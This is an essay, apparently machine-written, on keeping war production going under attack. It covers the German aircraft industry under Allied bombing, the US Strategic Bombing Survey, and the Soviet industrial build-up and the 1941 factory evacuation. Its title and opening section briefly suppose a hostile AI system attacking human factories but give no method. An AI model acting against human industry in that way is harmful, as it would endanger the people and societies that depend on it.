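# Keeping war production going under attack: Soviet evacuation, German dispersal and the case of a hostile AI

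## How war industry is attacked and how it can respond

War production is the making of weapons, ammunition and military equipment, and their parts and materials. In a long war, the side that can keep replacing its losses has a large advantage, so armies and air forces try to stop the enemy's factories as well as defeat its troops. Governments have tried to protect production by moving factories out of reach, splitting them among many small sites, building duplicates in advance, and hiding or burying them. The Soviet Union, Britain, Germany and Japan all used some of these methods during the Second World War, with very uneven results. Ukraine has been doing the same since Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022.

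A newer question is whether these methods would keep human factories running if a hostile AI system attacked them directly. That depends on which conditions made the methods work against armies and bombers, and on whether the AI would leave those conditions in place.

### From bauxite to test flight

Germany's standard single-engine fighter was the Messerschmitt Me 109, officially called the Bf 109 throughout the war (*Messerschmitt Bf 109G-10*, National Museum of the US Air Force). Its production is a good example to follow because American investigators examined the German aircraft industry's plants and papers at the end of the war. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) describes how the industry's parts fitted together.

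Most of the airframe, the aircraft's structure without its engine or equipment, was duralumin, a strong aluminium alloy. Aluminium comes from bauxite ore, and Germany used ore from France, Yugoslavia and Hungary. Parts that carried heavy loads, such as the landing-gear struts and the engine's crankshaft, had to be alloy steel, which was made in electric furnaces and needed small amounts of nickel, chromium, molybdenum and other metals. The fighter therefore depended on foreign mines and a steady supply of electricity even before workers cut the first sheet of metal.

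Rolling mills, presses and foundries turned the metal into sheet, forgings and castings, and furnaces heat-treated it to strengthen it. The airframe plant needed fairly few machine tools (powered machines, such as lathes and presses, that cut or shape metal parts). It depended more on jigs, the frames that hold parts in exact position so that sections made in different places fit together. The Germans copied each plant's working jigs from a master jig, and regularly sent the masters to be checked against a central control jig. A wing made in one town would fit a fuselage made in another only as long as these shipments continued.

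On the jigs, workers built wings, tail surfaces and fuselage sections. These were subassemblies, sections finished at one site and then joined to the others in final assembly. Engines were made separately. Daimler-Benz and several licensees built the DB 605, which powered most later Me 109s, in plants full of precision machine tools, then ran it on an elaborately instrumented test stand. Planners wanted an engine ready a month before its aircraft was due, allowed another two weeks to fit it out as a complete power unit, and tried to keep a month's supply in reserve. A raid on an engine plant might therefore not reduce aircraft deliveries for weeks.

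Aircraft also needed accessories, such as propellers, radiators, radios and magnetos (the devices that supply the ignition spark). Across 29 German models in September 1944, accessories took 22.7 per cent of the man-hours, against 48.2 per cent for the airframe, 27.8 for the engine and 1.3 for armament. Bosch of Stuttgart made practically all the magnetos, which made it a bottleneck, meaning a part, process or site without which the whole production chain stops. The American analysts thought that a raid on Bosch before September 1943 might have delayed the aircraft programme by several months.

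In hindsight, the analysts considered final assembly, the last stage, one of the worse places to attack. They would have preferred targets earlier in production, such as the forges that made crankshafts or the shops that housed the fuselage jigs. Even a finished fighter needed fuel and decent weather for its acceptance flight. Every stage also needed workers, and the German airframe industry alone had about 425,000 in October 1944. The economic historian Mark Harrison (2008) similarly writes in *Industry and the Economy* that Soviet arms plants needed machinery, power and raw materials, and that their workers needed food, clothing and somewhere to live.

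### Ways to stop it

Occupying the ground is the most complete form of attack, because the defender loses a region's plants, mines and power stations together and cannot recover them through repairs. Soviet arms production relied on mines, mills and equipment factories in Ukraine and the Black Sea region, and Harrison notes that Soviet war plans made no provision for giving up this territory. Germany later suffered similar losses. Steel output in the Reich and the countries it occupied fell from 2.57 million tons in July 1944 to 1 million in December, and lost territory accounted for about 490,000 tons of the drop, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945).

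Bombing a plant is much less final. Over Europe, only about a fifth of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Those that hit tended to damage the building more than its contents. Heavy machine tools often remained usable, though fire ruined their motors and controls. A German official reported in September 1944 that bombing had destroyed only about five per cent of the machine tools in the aircraft engine industry.

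An air force can also cut off a factory's supplies instead of bombing the factory itself. Fuel is the clearest example. Allied bombers hit every major German plant that made synthetic oil from coal, and the plants' output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September. Synthetic rubber production fell too, because a plant at Hüls used gas from oil plants in the Ruhr and a larger one at Schkopau used hydrogen from the oil plant at Leuna. Attacks on railways also affected many industries. German freight loadings fell from about 900,000 cars in a week of August 1944 to 214,000 in a week of March 1945.

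No one seriously attacked Germany's electric power supply. Allied planners believed that the German grid could switch current from one region to another to cover a loss. The US Strategic Bombing Survey later concluded that it could not, and calculated that the loss of 45 large generating stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of capacity. This may well be right, but it rests on arithmetic and the fears of German officials, because no one tested it.

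Attackers mostly targeted labour by bombing cities. Britain's Royal Air Force bombed German towns by night, partly to break the morale of the people who worked there. Production in the cities the Survey studied usually regained most of its earlier level within a few weeks. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, recalled in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* that the great raids on Hamburg eased the labour shortage in the shipyards, because people from banks, restaurants and shops became available to work there.

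### Ways to keep going

The simplest protection is to have more plant and machinery than the war requires. This excess capacity stands idle, or runs one shift a day, and can take over lost production. A factory on one shift can lose half its machines and, in theory at least, make just as much by running the other half for two shifts. Stocks of finished parts fill the gap while it reorganises. A government can also create excess capacity by building or equipping shadow factories before it needs them. These duplicate an existing producer and are usually run by a firm from another industry.

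Evacuation moves a factory's equipment and workers to a region the enemy cannot reach, but the plant produces nothing during the move. Dispersal keeps production within the enemy's reach but splits one plant's work among many smaller sites, so that no single raid can destroy much of it. Parts that used to cross a factory floor then have to travel by road or rail. Concealment relies on the attacker failing to find the plant. Going underground protects the machines from bombs, though the power lines, water mains and access roads usually stay on the surface.

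Much depended on repair. American bombers put Leuna, the largest of the synthetic oil plants, out of production on 12 May 1944. Several thousand men had it partly running about ten days later. The bombers returned on 28 May, but the plant restarted on 3 June and reached 75 per cent of capacity by early July. Two more rounds of bombing and repair followed in July, and each time the plant restarted within three days. Eventually the bombers came back faster than the crews could rebuild. Over 22 attacks, they dropped 18,328 tons of bombs, and Leuna averaged 9 per cent of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. Whether repair is worth the effort depends on how restoration time, the time from the loss or removal of a plant until it produces again, compares with the interval between attacks.

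### Conquest and bombing

The Soviet Union and Germany both had to save their arms industries, but from different dangers. The main threat to Soviet factories after the invasion of June 1941 was the German army. Any factory in its path would be lost for good unless it was moved before the front arrived. But the country was large enough to have a safe rear area, territory that the attacker can neither occupy nor bomb effectively. Of the more than 1,500 enterprises that left the war zone by the end of 1941, nearly half went to the Urals and most of the others to the Volga region, western Siberia, Kazakhstan and central Asia. Some had not gone far enough, and the German advance on Stalingrad in 1942 set off a second, smaller evacuation. But German troops never got near the Urals, and Germany had given up on using long-range bombers against Allied industry, which the US Strategic Bombing Survey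 counted as a strategic error of the first order.

German industrialists also thought for some years that they had territory beyond the reach of attack. The aircraft maker Focke-Wulf decided late in 1941 to leave Bremen, which British bombers could reach, and set up far to the east in Marienburg, Posen, Cottbus and Sorau. Messerschmitt believed that its main plants in Bavaria, at Augsburg and Regensburg, were already out of range of bombers based in Britain, and saw its mistake only in 1943, the year American bombers hit Regensburg hard. In November 1943 American bombers flying from Italy hit the Me 109 plant at Wiener Neustadt, near Vienna, and in February 1944 large formations attacked targets deep inside Germany for several days running, with fighter escort all the way. Focke-Wulf's eastern plants came under attack as well. Distance had protected these plants only while the attacker's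 aircraft could not cover it.

After that there was hardly anywhere in Germany to evacuate to. But a bombed plant remained in German hands, so its owners could dig out the machines and start again, which no Soviet manager could do with a plant behind German lines. Soviet managers had to stay ahead of the German advance only until the trains arrived, although restarting the factories brought its own troubles. In Germany the attacks continued and grew heavier. Allied air forces dropped 150,700 tons of bombs on the country in all of 1943, and 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944. The Soviet record is therefore evidence only about countries that have somewhere to move their industry.

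### Judging the results

Output is the obvious measure of success, but it can mislead. The German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, against 15,596 in 1942, before bombing had touched the plants. Many of the later aircraft were small fighters, so the rise was smaller by weight. The Survey's staff also could not work out where all the fighters had gone, and acknowledged that German officials might have inflated the figures. Total output also doesn't show how much a country would have produced if it had not been attacked, so the Survey relied on comparing output with plans to estimate that Germany lost some 18,000 aircraft to bombing.

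Restoration times need similar care, because a plant can resume production long before it recovers its full output. The rubber plant at Hüls closed for a month after a raid in June 1943, took three months to get back to 72 per cent of capacity, and needed seven to reach full production. Among the evacuated Soviet plants, the Kharkov tractor factory was delivering tanks after seven weeks, while some others were still idle at the end of 1942 because they lacked workers.

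The toll in labour and lives is the hardest to attribute to any one measure. Germany put as many as 350,000 men to work on rebuilding, dispersing and burying its oil plants. In October 1944 foreigners made up 36 per cent of its airframe workforce, many of them coerced, and prisoners of war and Jews made up another 12 per cent. Air raids killed at least 305,000 people in Germany. Harrison thinks at least 2,000 Soviet civilians probably died prematurely on an average day in 1942. Prisoners in labour camps and people trapped in besieged Leningrad made up a disproportionate share of them, so it would be wrong to attribute these deaths to the moving of factories as such. But they were among the consequences of putting more than 60 per cent of the economy's output into the war.

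### The Bombing Survey

Much of what is known about German and Japanese factories under attack comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, set it up in November 1944 at President Roosevelt's request, with Franklin D'Olier, an insurance executive, as chairman. It had places for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 600 enlisted men. Its teams followed close behind the armies to reach records before they disappeared, and four members were killed. They inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, questioned thousands of Germans, including nearly all the surviving leaders, and found papers in barns, caves, a hen house and two coffins. After similar work in Japan, the survey had produced 212 European and 108 Pacific reports, according to the National Archives' guide *Holocaust-Era Assets*. The investigators could not enter Soviet-held territory,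 which included the eastern towns to which Focke-Wulf had moved.

The US Army Air Forces helped to design the Survey, although they had the most to gain from a favourable verdict because they wanted to become a separate service after the war. Their commander, General Arnold, told D'Olier that he wanted an impartial chairman but also, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the report would serve as a basis for planning the postwar air force. In *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?*, Gentile (2001) found from the officers' correspondence that they had settled the Survey's questions and structure between March and November 1944, before most of the civilians arrived. One planning unit had suggested that the work might eventually help show whether America had been right to put so much into air power, but the officers chose to ask how effective the bombing had been. Gentile concludes that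 a truly impartial report was never possible. David MacIsaac's 1976 book, the first on the Survey, had assumed that it was impartial.

Gentile's criticism applies most strongly to the Survey's verdicts, such as the claim that Allied air power was "decisive" in Western Europe, and to its guesses about attacks that never took place. It applies less to the factory records. The same *Summary Report* concedes that the raids on ball-bearing plants, despite heavy bomber losses, had no measurable effect on essential war production, and that aircraft output rose after the heaviest raids on the aircraft plants. An air force seeking good publicity would be unlikely to invent these findings.

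Survey members also disagreed with one another about the attack on transport. The *Summary Report* calls it the decisive blow. Horace Gilbert, who had worked on the aircraft study, wrote in *The Air Offensive Against Germany* in 1946 that the strategic bombing of transport did not seem to have been especially successful. He pointed out that Germany ran more than a thousand trains through some of the worst-bombed yards to mount its Ardennes offensive of December 1944. The two assessments differ partly because Gilbert attributed much of the damage to air attacks in support of the advancing armies, while the *Summary Report* counts all the attacks together.

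German witnesses also had reputations to protect, and the aircraft analysts complained of a good deal of "buck passing" in the interrogations. Documents that neither side wrote for the investigators provide a useful check. *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*, by Budraß, Scherner and Streb, uses the annual audits of seven firms, together about half of the German aircraft industry, to re-examine the boom in arms output that historians usually credit to the armaments minister, Albert Speer.

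## Building plants inland before the war: the Soviet east to 1941

A rear area can take in evacuated factories only if it has the steel, electricity and railways to run them. The Soviet Union began building these in the Urals and Siberia in the late 1920s. By June 1941 it had two very large steelworks and several big engineering plants there. But most of its arms factories were still in the west, where it kept adding new ones until the year before the invasion.

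### Steel and tractors in the east

In July 1925 Stalin wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov that plans for new factories should take account of geography. He expected the country's main rear in a war to be the Urals, the Volga region and the Black Earth lands of the south, and he considered Leningrad quite unsuitable. He was afraid that officials would start building near the border. Davydov (2022), in *Territorial Distribution of Soviet Industry in Context of Preparation of USSR*, quotes the letter as the shared view of the party leadership at the time.

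The biggest result was a pair of steelworks that the state began under the first five-year plan (1928–32), its first programme of forced industrialisation. Magnitogorsk, in the southern Urals, had a mountain of iron ore but no suitable coal, while Kuznetsk, in western Siberia, had a large coalfield but too little ore. Trains carried coal some 2,000 kilometres west to Magnitogorsk and took ore back to Kuznetsk. Both works lit their first blast furnaces in 1932. The long haul was expensive and tied up many wagons, so the planners later turned to nearer coal from Karaganda in Kazakhstan and to ore mines closer to Kuznetsk. The mines, the furnaces and the railway between them were all far from the frontier, a great advantage for a country expecting an attack from the west.

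For a few years investment moved east as well. The share of investment in the main iron and steel works that went to plants on the Volga and beyond rose from 12 per cent in 1928 to 35 per cent in 1930 and nearly 60 per cent in 1931, according to ministry figures that Davydov cites. In 1927 regional planners had drawn up a scheme to raise the engineering output of the Urals fivefold over three five-year plans. It included 14 very large plants, among them a tractor factory at Chelyabinsk, the Uralmash heavy machinery works and an aircraft engine works at Perm. A factory that makes tracked tractors already has much of what a tank factory needs, such as foundries, heavy cranes and engine shops. The Chelyabinsk factory merged with evacuated tank and engine plants during the war.

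Soviet planners meant to convert civilian factories to arms production in a war. In the First World War, Russia's specialised arms works had proved far too small, and most of the munitions had come from other factories. In 1924 two industry officials proposed dividing plants into "cadre" and "reserve" (Barber, Harrison and colleagues, 2000, *The structure and development of the Soviet defence-industry complex*). Cadre plants would make weapons in peacetime and replace the first losses of a war. Reserve plants would do civilian work until a mobilisation plan switched them to arms. Conversion did not always go smoothly. The Stalingrad tractor factory, which made tank parts and assembled tanks during the 1930s, was the slowest of the country's tank producers.

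### Why the move inland stalled

The eastern share of investment in iron and steel dropped after 1931, to an average of 36 per cent a year under the second five-year plan (1933–37). That was still three times the 1928 share. But building cost more in regions with few roads, power lines or houses, and Davydov considers the investment quite inadequate.

The planners had started more projects than the country could finish. When money and materials ran short, they froze many sites and closed the most expensive, which were the eastern ones. Davydov thinks they could have slowed down, but chose to keep up the pace by building where it was cheaper. Harrison (1990), in *Stalinist Industrialisation and the Test of War*, gives much the same explanation. He says officials were rewarded for quick results, and a new plant in an established industrial region always started producing sooner. He adds that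 a slower programme would not have made the eastern plants easy to afford, because the railways, power supply and housing they needed would have raised the total cost of industrialisation.

Some politicians also expected the Soviet border to move west soon. In November 1929 Vlas Chubar, the head of the Ukrainian government, opposed giving priority to the east for that reason. Tverdyukova (2010), in *Spatial placement of industry and population in the USSR in 1930s*, argues that locating new industrial centres to suit defence needs was not a rational way to industrialise quickly. This may well be true economically, since an inland plant cost more in every year of peace and was worth the extra money only if an invader reached the cheaper sites.

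The third five-year plan, which a party congress approved in March 1939, called for duplicate plants in the east so that the country would no longer depend on single works elsewhere. The plan's directives assigned 39 per cent of construction work to the eastern regions, but those regions received 25 per cent in 1938 and 24 per cent in 1939. In October 1940 Gosplan, the state planning commission, reported that no new blast furnace had started up in the remoter regions in the plan's first two and a half years. Oil refineries were unfinished, and a planned lorry factory did not exist. The largest heavy industrial plants by workforce were still in Ukraine, including a steelworks at Mariupol with 17,800 employees.

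### New arms plants near the frontier

Arms factories depended heavily on nearby suppliers, and the government kept building them near those suppliers. In April 1940, after the war with Finland, Stalin told a meeting that Leningrad had 30 to 35 per cent of the country's defence industry, so the country's fate depended on the city's safety. Three months later the party and government ordered three aircraft factories and an aircraft engine factory for Leningrad, with 50,000 workers. In August they decided to expand aircraft production in the south and west, and the aircraft ministry began building large plants in Kiev, Kharkov, Dnepropetrovsk, Zaporozhye and Rostov. In October they added Minsk, Mogilev and three cities in the newly annexed Baltic republics, close to German territory.

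The rest of the chain was just as exposed. Works at Volkhov, east of Leningrad, and on the Dnieper made 60 per cent of the aluminium for aircraft. Of the four largest tank factories, two were in Leningrad, one in Kharkov and one in Moscow. Davydov reports that more than 80 per cent of defence enterprises, including 94 per cent of aircraft plants, were in the battle zone or near the front in 1941. This category is broad, and the Germans did not capture every plant near the front, but very few aircraft factories could expect to keep working undisturbed.

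In the short term, this siting policy let the state start up new plants and raise output quickly when rearmament was urgent, as Harrison (1994) notes in *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II*. But the war plans provided only for defence at the frontier, so they gave no one a reason to consider the policy's risk. In May 1940 the Leningrad party set up a commission to move some factories nearer to their raw materials, but Davydov found no evidence that any important production left the city.

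Factories, towns and ministries also had mobilisation plans for switching to war work. Planners had to assume that the Red Army would soon be on a winning offensive, and the repression of the late 1930s kept them from estimating realistically what a long or losing war would require. Harrison calls much of this planning superficial or fanciful. Even so, nearly everyone knew that they were supposed to do something at once, and many factories had practice. Well before the war, hundreds of civilian producers were supplying ammunition, tank parts and special steels. Output of all kinds of munitions in the third quarter of 1941 was two to three times that of the first quarter. Longer working hours and spare capacity in the arms plants contributed, so the rise can't all be credited to the reserve system.

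### Interchangeable parts

Soviet arms factories still had a strong craft tradition at the start of the 1930s. Engineers kept making small improvements to approved designs. These changes interrupted production, raised costs, and meant that a pin made in one factory might not fit a socket made in another.

From 1933 the government tried to replace this with mass production, using new sets of drawings called Type "B". These were meant to make every manufacturer of a weapon use the same measurements and materials, so that their parts would be interchangeable. The government also hoped to cut costs and rely less on highly skilled workers. Harrison and Davies (1997), in *The Soviet military-economic effort during the second five-year plan (1933-1937)*, describe how hard the factories resisted. Sixty-seven of the main arms plants were due to change over in 1935. By 5 September the artillery and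 ammunition industries had transferred only 29 of 139 products, and even those incompletely. Managers wanted a delay because they would otherwise have to stop production for a time. The army obtained a telegram in which the head of the armaments industry told a factory director to meet the output target and to use the old drawings if the new ones were not ready.

The aircraft industry was changing over to new models at the same time. It delivered 859 of the 1,334 aircraft planned for the first ten months of 1935, and only one of those belonged to the three most important new types. By Harrison and Davies's count, the number of weapons the army bought that year fell by more than a quarter. They think the count exaggerates the fall, since it doesn't reflect the greater value of newer weapons, but 1935 was clearly a bad year. The government eventually got the changes it wanted, and the worst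 of the disruption was over before the war.

By 1943 Soviet weapons cost, on average, about three-fifths as much per unit as in 1940. Prices alone are weak evidence of greater efficiency because the state was forcing them down, but Harrison shows that the hours of work in each tank, aircraft and gun also fell. Soviet factories made fewer models than German ones, in longer runs. Much of the saving must have come from those wartime runs, so the pre-war reform cannot explain all of it, but Harrison argues that factories and work teams could not have managed them without the earlier experience. In *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, Harrison concludes by elimination that mass production explains the Soviet lead in output. The two countries had prepared in similar ways and most of the obvious differences favoured Germany, yet the Soviet Union made more weapons and made them sooner. This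 kind of argument can miss a cause nobody has listed, so the fall in working hours is firmer evidence.

Standard drawings probably also made production easier to move. Inexperienced workers at a new plant can make a part from a fixed drawing, while craft production depends on people who know how earlier pieces were altered to fit.

### Preparation or waste

Stalin was sure that his policies had prepared the country, and in February 1946 he described the war as an examination that the Soviet system had passed. Mikhail Gorbachev, who criticised Stalin in other respects, wrote in 1987 that the country would have been defenceless without industrialisation. Historians have been less sure, and they disagree about when the economy shifted towards preparing for war.

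David Stone, the author of *Hammer and Rifle*, argued that the Soviet economy was already highly militarised by the end of the first five-year plan in 1932. He pointed to the army's influence over plans and to the military character of many institutions. The economic historian R. W. Davies replied that defence still took a small share of the country's resources then, and that full militarisation came only in the late 1930s. Budget figures support Davies on spending:

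| Year | Defence share of state budget |
|---|---|
| 1928/29 | 10.0% |
| 1932 | 10.6% |
| 1935 | 11.1% |
| 1936 | 16.1% |
| 1940 | 32.6% |

Harrison and Davies compiled these figures from archival records for 1932 to 1936 and a published Soviet work for 1928/29 and 1940. The government's published defence figures for 1931 to 1934 were far too low. The state budget was growing very fast, so an unchanged share of it could pay for far more arms, and weapons purchases roughly quadrupled between 1930 and 1932. The core defence industry also grew from 45 establishments at the end of the 1920s to 183 in December 1936, but only to 218 by 1939. Most of the plants therefore existed before the steepest rise in spending. This fits Harrison's view that both men were partly right, because Stalin first built up the means to mobilise quickly and only later the forces.

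Stone also suggests that this militarisation nearly destroyed the security it was supposed to protect. The fate of the weapons is good evidence for this view. Soviet factories made nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft from 1930 to 1940, but many of those in service in June 1941 were unusable or lost almost at once. Far worse, millions of people starved in the early 1930s as the state seized grain and forced peasants into collective farms to control the food supply. Harrison thinks industry grew in spite of this policy, but he accepts that control of the harvest later enabled the state to feed the army and the arms workers when there was not enough food for everyone.

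In the 1990 article Harrison tests Stalin's claim against the course of the war. The Soviet Union fought its decisive battles with no more than two-thirds of the industrial plant and other capital it had in 1940, because it had lost the rest in the invasion. It could therefore have managed with slower growth before the war if it had lost less when the Germans came. Harrison thinks it "a good bet" that slower growth with more building inland would have worked. He is less persuaded by the economist Alec Nove's suggestion that milder policies might have won enough loyalty to make up for a smaller industry. He thinks that loyalty would soon have run out without munitions, as it had in the First World War.

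Harrison rejects another argument for waiting, that people in wartime did things no peacetime government could have asked of them. Builders did re-establish a Moscow steelworks in the Urals in 75 days in the winter of 1941. But the moved plants overloaded the railways and power stations of regions that were not ready for them, and the civilian economy came close to collapse in 1942.

Davydov goes further and argues that the state could have carried out the changes of 1941–43 before the war, which would have left it with fewer factories in total but more still working after the invasion. This is probably too optimistic, because the wartime arms industry in the east relied heavily on machines that western factories had accumulated over many years. The argument is stronger for the plants ordered in 1940. The government could have put the aircraft factories meant for Minsk and Riga in the Urals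 instead, though they would have cost more and taken longer to build.

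## Moving factories out of reach: the Soviet evacuation of 1941

When Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, the Soviet government had no plan for moving its arms industry. In the purge of 1937–38 it had executed or imprisoned officers who thought the army might have to give ground to an invader. After that, the idea of a deep invasion counted as treason (Harrison 1992, *Barbarossa*), so nobody prepared the factories for evacuation or even for air raids. During the retreat, officials had to work out how to move them.

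### The first orders

On the second day of the war Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals. On the third day he ordered the country's main rolling mill for tank armour moved out of Mariupol, in southern Ukraine. Harrison thinks these orders make sense only as insurance against a long war fought deep inside the country. They also count against the common view that Stalin was too shocked to act.

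On 24 June the party and government set up an Evacuation Council to decide which plants should leave, when, and by what transport. Lazar Kaganovich, who ran the railways, chaired it, with Alexei Kosygin and Nikolai Shvernik as his deputies. Anastas Mikoyan, another senior minister, joined soon afterwards. He recalled in his memoirs that by early July Kaganovich plainly could not keep the Council working properly. Shvernik replaced Kaganovich on 3 July, the same day that the State Defence Committee (GKO), which served as Stalin's war cabinet, ordered 26 armaments factories to move. The first aircraft factory began moving on 9 July.

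Mukhin (2025), in *Everything for the Front, Everything for Victory!*, dates the start of the mass evacuation of arms factories to 10 October, more than three months into the war, and thinks the delay did noticeable harm. Mukhin blames the delay partly on Kaganovich and partly on officials who were slow to adjust to war. Between 22 June and 10 August the government gave Gosplan's department for military engineering 39 instructions, and it carried out only one on time. When the aircraft minister arrived in Ufa at six one evening that autumn, the provincial party offices were almost empty because the first secretary took from five to eight for dinner.

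The October date comes from Mukhin's earlier work on the aircraft industry and may fit that industry better than others. The same article also places the start of mass evacuation in the war's third month, which ended in September. But the government was certainly still arguing over major plants in early autumn, as the records of one Moscow factory show in detail.

### The Stalin car works

The Stalin car works, or ZIS, was the largest engineering plant in Moscow and made lorries for the army. *Evacuation of Moscow Automobile Plant named after Stalin during Great Patriotic War* (Pyankov and Sushkov, 2024) reconstructs its move using the Evacuation Council's files. No site in the rear had enough floor space and electricity for the whole works, so on 16 July its ministry proposed dividing it among factories in Omsk, Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk provinces. The ministry wanted 5,800 wagons just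 for duplicates of the machinery the works needed to keep running. Gosplan replied on 25 July that aircraft, weapons and ammunition plants had already taken the most important of these buildings. It suggested that the ministries agree on a list of sites within three days, but they argued until October.

The director, Ivan Likhachev, kept looking for a site. On 15 August three engineers from the works wrote to Stalin to complain that the question had dragged on for a month and a half. Gosplan also asked the Council to postpone its plans for Moscow's engineering plants, because the aircraft, weapons and ammunition factories had to go first. In late August Likhachev sent two engineers to inspect some customs warehouses at Ulyanovsk, on the Volga. The foreign trade ministry owned them and did not want to give them up, but Gosplan and the provincial party committee sided with the works. On 10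 October Shvernik put the Ulyanovsk proposal to the GKO, and Stalin approved it.

The next day the GKO ordered the railways to provide 3,500 wagons and the river fleet to provide ten barges. Managers explained the move to the workforce on the evening of 15 October, and that night crews began to dismantle, pack and load the machines. The order covered only the equipment for making passenger cars, along with unused machinery and metal structures. But the Germans were approaching Moscow, and by 15 November the works had sent off 7,460 of the 7,687 pieces of equipment on its evacuation list. By then only 2,504 of the 15,000 employees due to move had left, along with 3,844 of their 30,000 relatives.

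The ministry reported to the Council almost every day on the loading:

| Date in 1941 | Wagons to be loaded under the plan | Wagons available at the works | Wagons loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October | 240 | 475 | 146 |
| 25 October | 280 | 673 | 273 |
| 4 November | 300 | 528 | 240 |
| 13 November | 170 | 51 | 52 |

In late October ZIS had more wagons than its crews could fill, because heavy machinery took a long time to load. By the middle of November it had too few. Moscow and the surrounding province were evacuating 498 enterprises, not counting smaller local ones, and the Council complained that the railways regularly failed to deliver the wagons they had promised. It also complained that wagons often went to whoever was best at getting hold of them, regardless of the plant's importance. ZIS, which at one point had several hundred empty wagons in its sidings, may have been one of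 the plants that benefited.

So many factories left at once that their trains jammed the lines around the capital. Trains from ZIS and from a ball-bearing works stood for 10 to 16 days, some 50 to 100 kilometres out and others still on Moscow's ring railway. On 30 November, after six weeks of loading, the GKO changed the destinations and divided ZIS among four towns, with engines going to Miass, chassis and light tanks to Ulyanovsk, forging and pressing to Chelyabinsk, and smaller components to Shadrinsk. By 5 December 5,747 wagons had left Moscow, but the ministry's report listed only about 980 arrivals. Nearly half of the 290 that had reached Troitsk then had to go on to Chelyabinsk or Miass. The barges fared worse, because the rivers froze and held them up for the winter. In mid-December ZIS could not unload two of them because it lacked a tractor and some wagons.

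By then the Red Army had stopped the Germans outside Moscow. On 11 December the Council forbade ministries to remove any more machine tools from the city without special permission. On 6 January 1942 the GKO ordered ZIS to start making lorries in Moscow again. The plant had sent away 12,800 pieces of equipment in 7,708 wagons, and 4,500 pieces came back. Some of the returning wagons had never reached their destination.

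### Wagons without papers

ZIS knew where to send its machines, but officials near the front often had no time to list what they were sending or decide where it should go, especially for raw materials and food. Wagons also got separated from factory trains. Potemkina (2023) reports in *The Soviet Experience of Managing Evacuated Freight in 1941–1942* that by 18 July the railways already had more than a thousand wagons without documents. The government had just planned 17 depots for their contents, and within two weeks it needed 16 more. Vladimir, east of Moscow, received 104 such wagons but had storage space for about 50.

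The depots moved east with the retreat. Officials opened new ones in towns such as Yaroslavl and Voronezh in August, and in Penza, Saratov and Stalingrad in September. In October and November they closed some of these and opened others in Chelyabinsk, Sverdlovsk, Ufa and Orsk, in or near the Urals.

At first Gosplan tried to decide from Moscow who should get each machine. Local officials were slow to send it lists, while factory directors wrote asking for equipment they had lost on the way, or for any they could use. After about a month Gosplan asked for permission to distribute machinery without government approval each time. In October one engineering ministry got permission to send its own staff to the depots to pick out machines for new ammunition plants. Provincial officials drew up their own rules for sorting the rest. Potemkina sees this as a shift from extreme centralisation to local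 initiative. The change must have brought some idle machines into use sooner, although a factory that had lost a lathe might then have had to manage without it.

Thieves took food, warm clothes and boots from the depots. Of the people whom courts in the rear convicted of stealing freight over one eight-month period, 39 per cent were transport workers. On 25 December the GKO set up a committee under Mikoyan to clear stranded freight from the railways, and the Evacuation Council's staff went to work for it. Even so, in March 1942 about 30 undocumented wagons were still at Ufa station, where they had been for four or five months.

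### Counting what moved

Harrison puts the evacuation at about a million wagonloads and roughly estimates that it may have involved up to one-eighth of Soviet industry's assets. *The Modern Russian Historiography of the Evacuation of Industry* (Potemkina and Klimanov, 2020) compares counts of the factories evacuated, which differ in what they include. A common total for January 1942 is 1,523 enterprises, of which 1,360 were defence plants. Mukhin's figures are similar, at about 1,500 large enterprises and 1,350 defence plants. The lower number in each pair is part of the higher one, not a rival estimate.

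The word "defence" must also cover much more than weapons factories. In a recent official history of the war, only 412 of the plants given sites in the rear belonged to the ministries responsible for aircraft, tanks, armaments, ammunition and mortars. Another 199 belonged to the iron and steel ministry. Some accounts of the evacuation give totals of more than 2,500 enterprises, which probably include small works as well as large ones.

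At least 1,215 of the 1,523 evacuated enterprises went to the Russian republic, with 667 going to the Urals, 244 to western Siberia, 226 to the Volga region and 78 to eastern Siberia. Regional counts differ too, and one historian counts 96 arms plants moved to Siberia while another counts 124. Potemkina and Klimanov point out that writers often fail to distinguish an evacuated enterprise from a consignment of evacuated equipment. Writers also seldom work out how many of the evacuated plants started up again. Many of the records are still secret, so better totals may have to wait.

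### Leaving too early or too late

Moving a factory early stopped its production while the army still needed its weapons and hurt morale, but waiting too long meant losing the factory. The front soon caught up with plants that had moved only a short way, while longer journeys tied up wagons that could have returned for another load. The same railways also had to carry troops and ammunition west to a front that kept moving.

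The lost production was large. Soviet factories made more than 2,200 aircraft a month in the third quarter of 1941 but barely 1,000 a month in the fourth. Monthly deliveries of the T-34 and KV, the newer medium and heavy tanks, fell from 540 to 400. In December the aircraft factories met only 39 per cent of their plan, and the aircraft engine factories 24 per cent. Harrison attributes the fall in aircraft and tanks to the number of plants then in transit. Shortages of steel, coal and power must have contributed as well. The drop came during the battle of Moscow, when the army most needed the weapons.

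Delay harmed the evacuation of some tank plants. The historian N. N. Melnikov, whose work Potemkina and Klimanov summarise, found that the government put off the orders to western factories until the last moment and so lost a large part of their capacity and workers, above all in Ukraine. But an early start did not guarantee success. Stalin had brought up moving Leningrad's Kirov factory on the second day of the war, yet Melnikov thinks the evacuation of the city's tank plants went less well than Soviet historians used to say.

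Moscow did not fall, so with hindsight ZIS could have stayed where it was. Pyankov and Sushkov defend the decision to move it, arguing that if the city had fallen, the country would have lost machines and skilled workers it could not replace. This seems right, given what anyone could have known in mid-October. The three months of argument had also accidentally kept most of the plant working in Moscow until then.

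Harrison doubts that it makes sense to ask whether the evacuation could have been more efficient. That goes a little too far, since better records and earlier agreement on sites would have saved wagons whatever the Germans did. His doubt is more reasonable about timing. An order to leave Kharkov in July would have saved more machinery but lost weeks of tank production, and no one could have known in July that the city would fall in October.

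### What stayed behind

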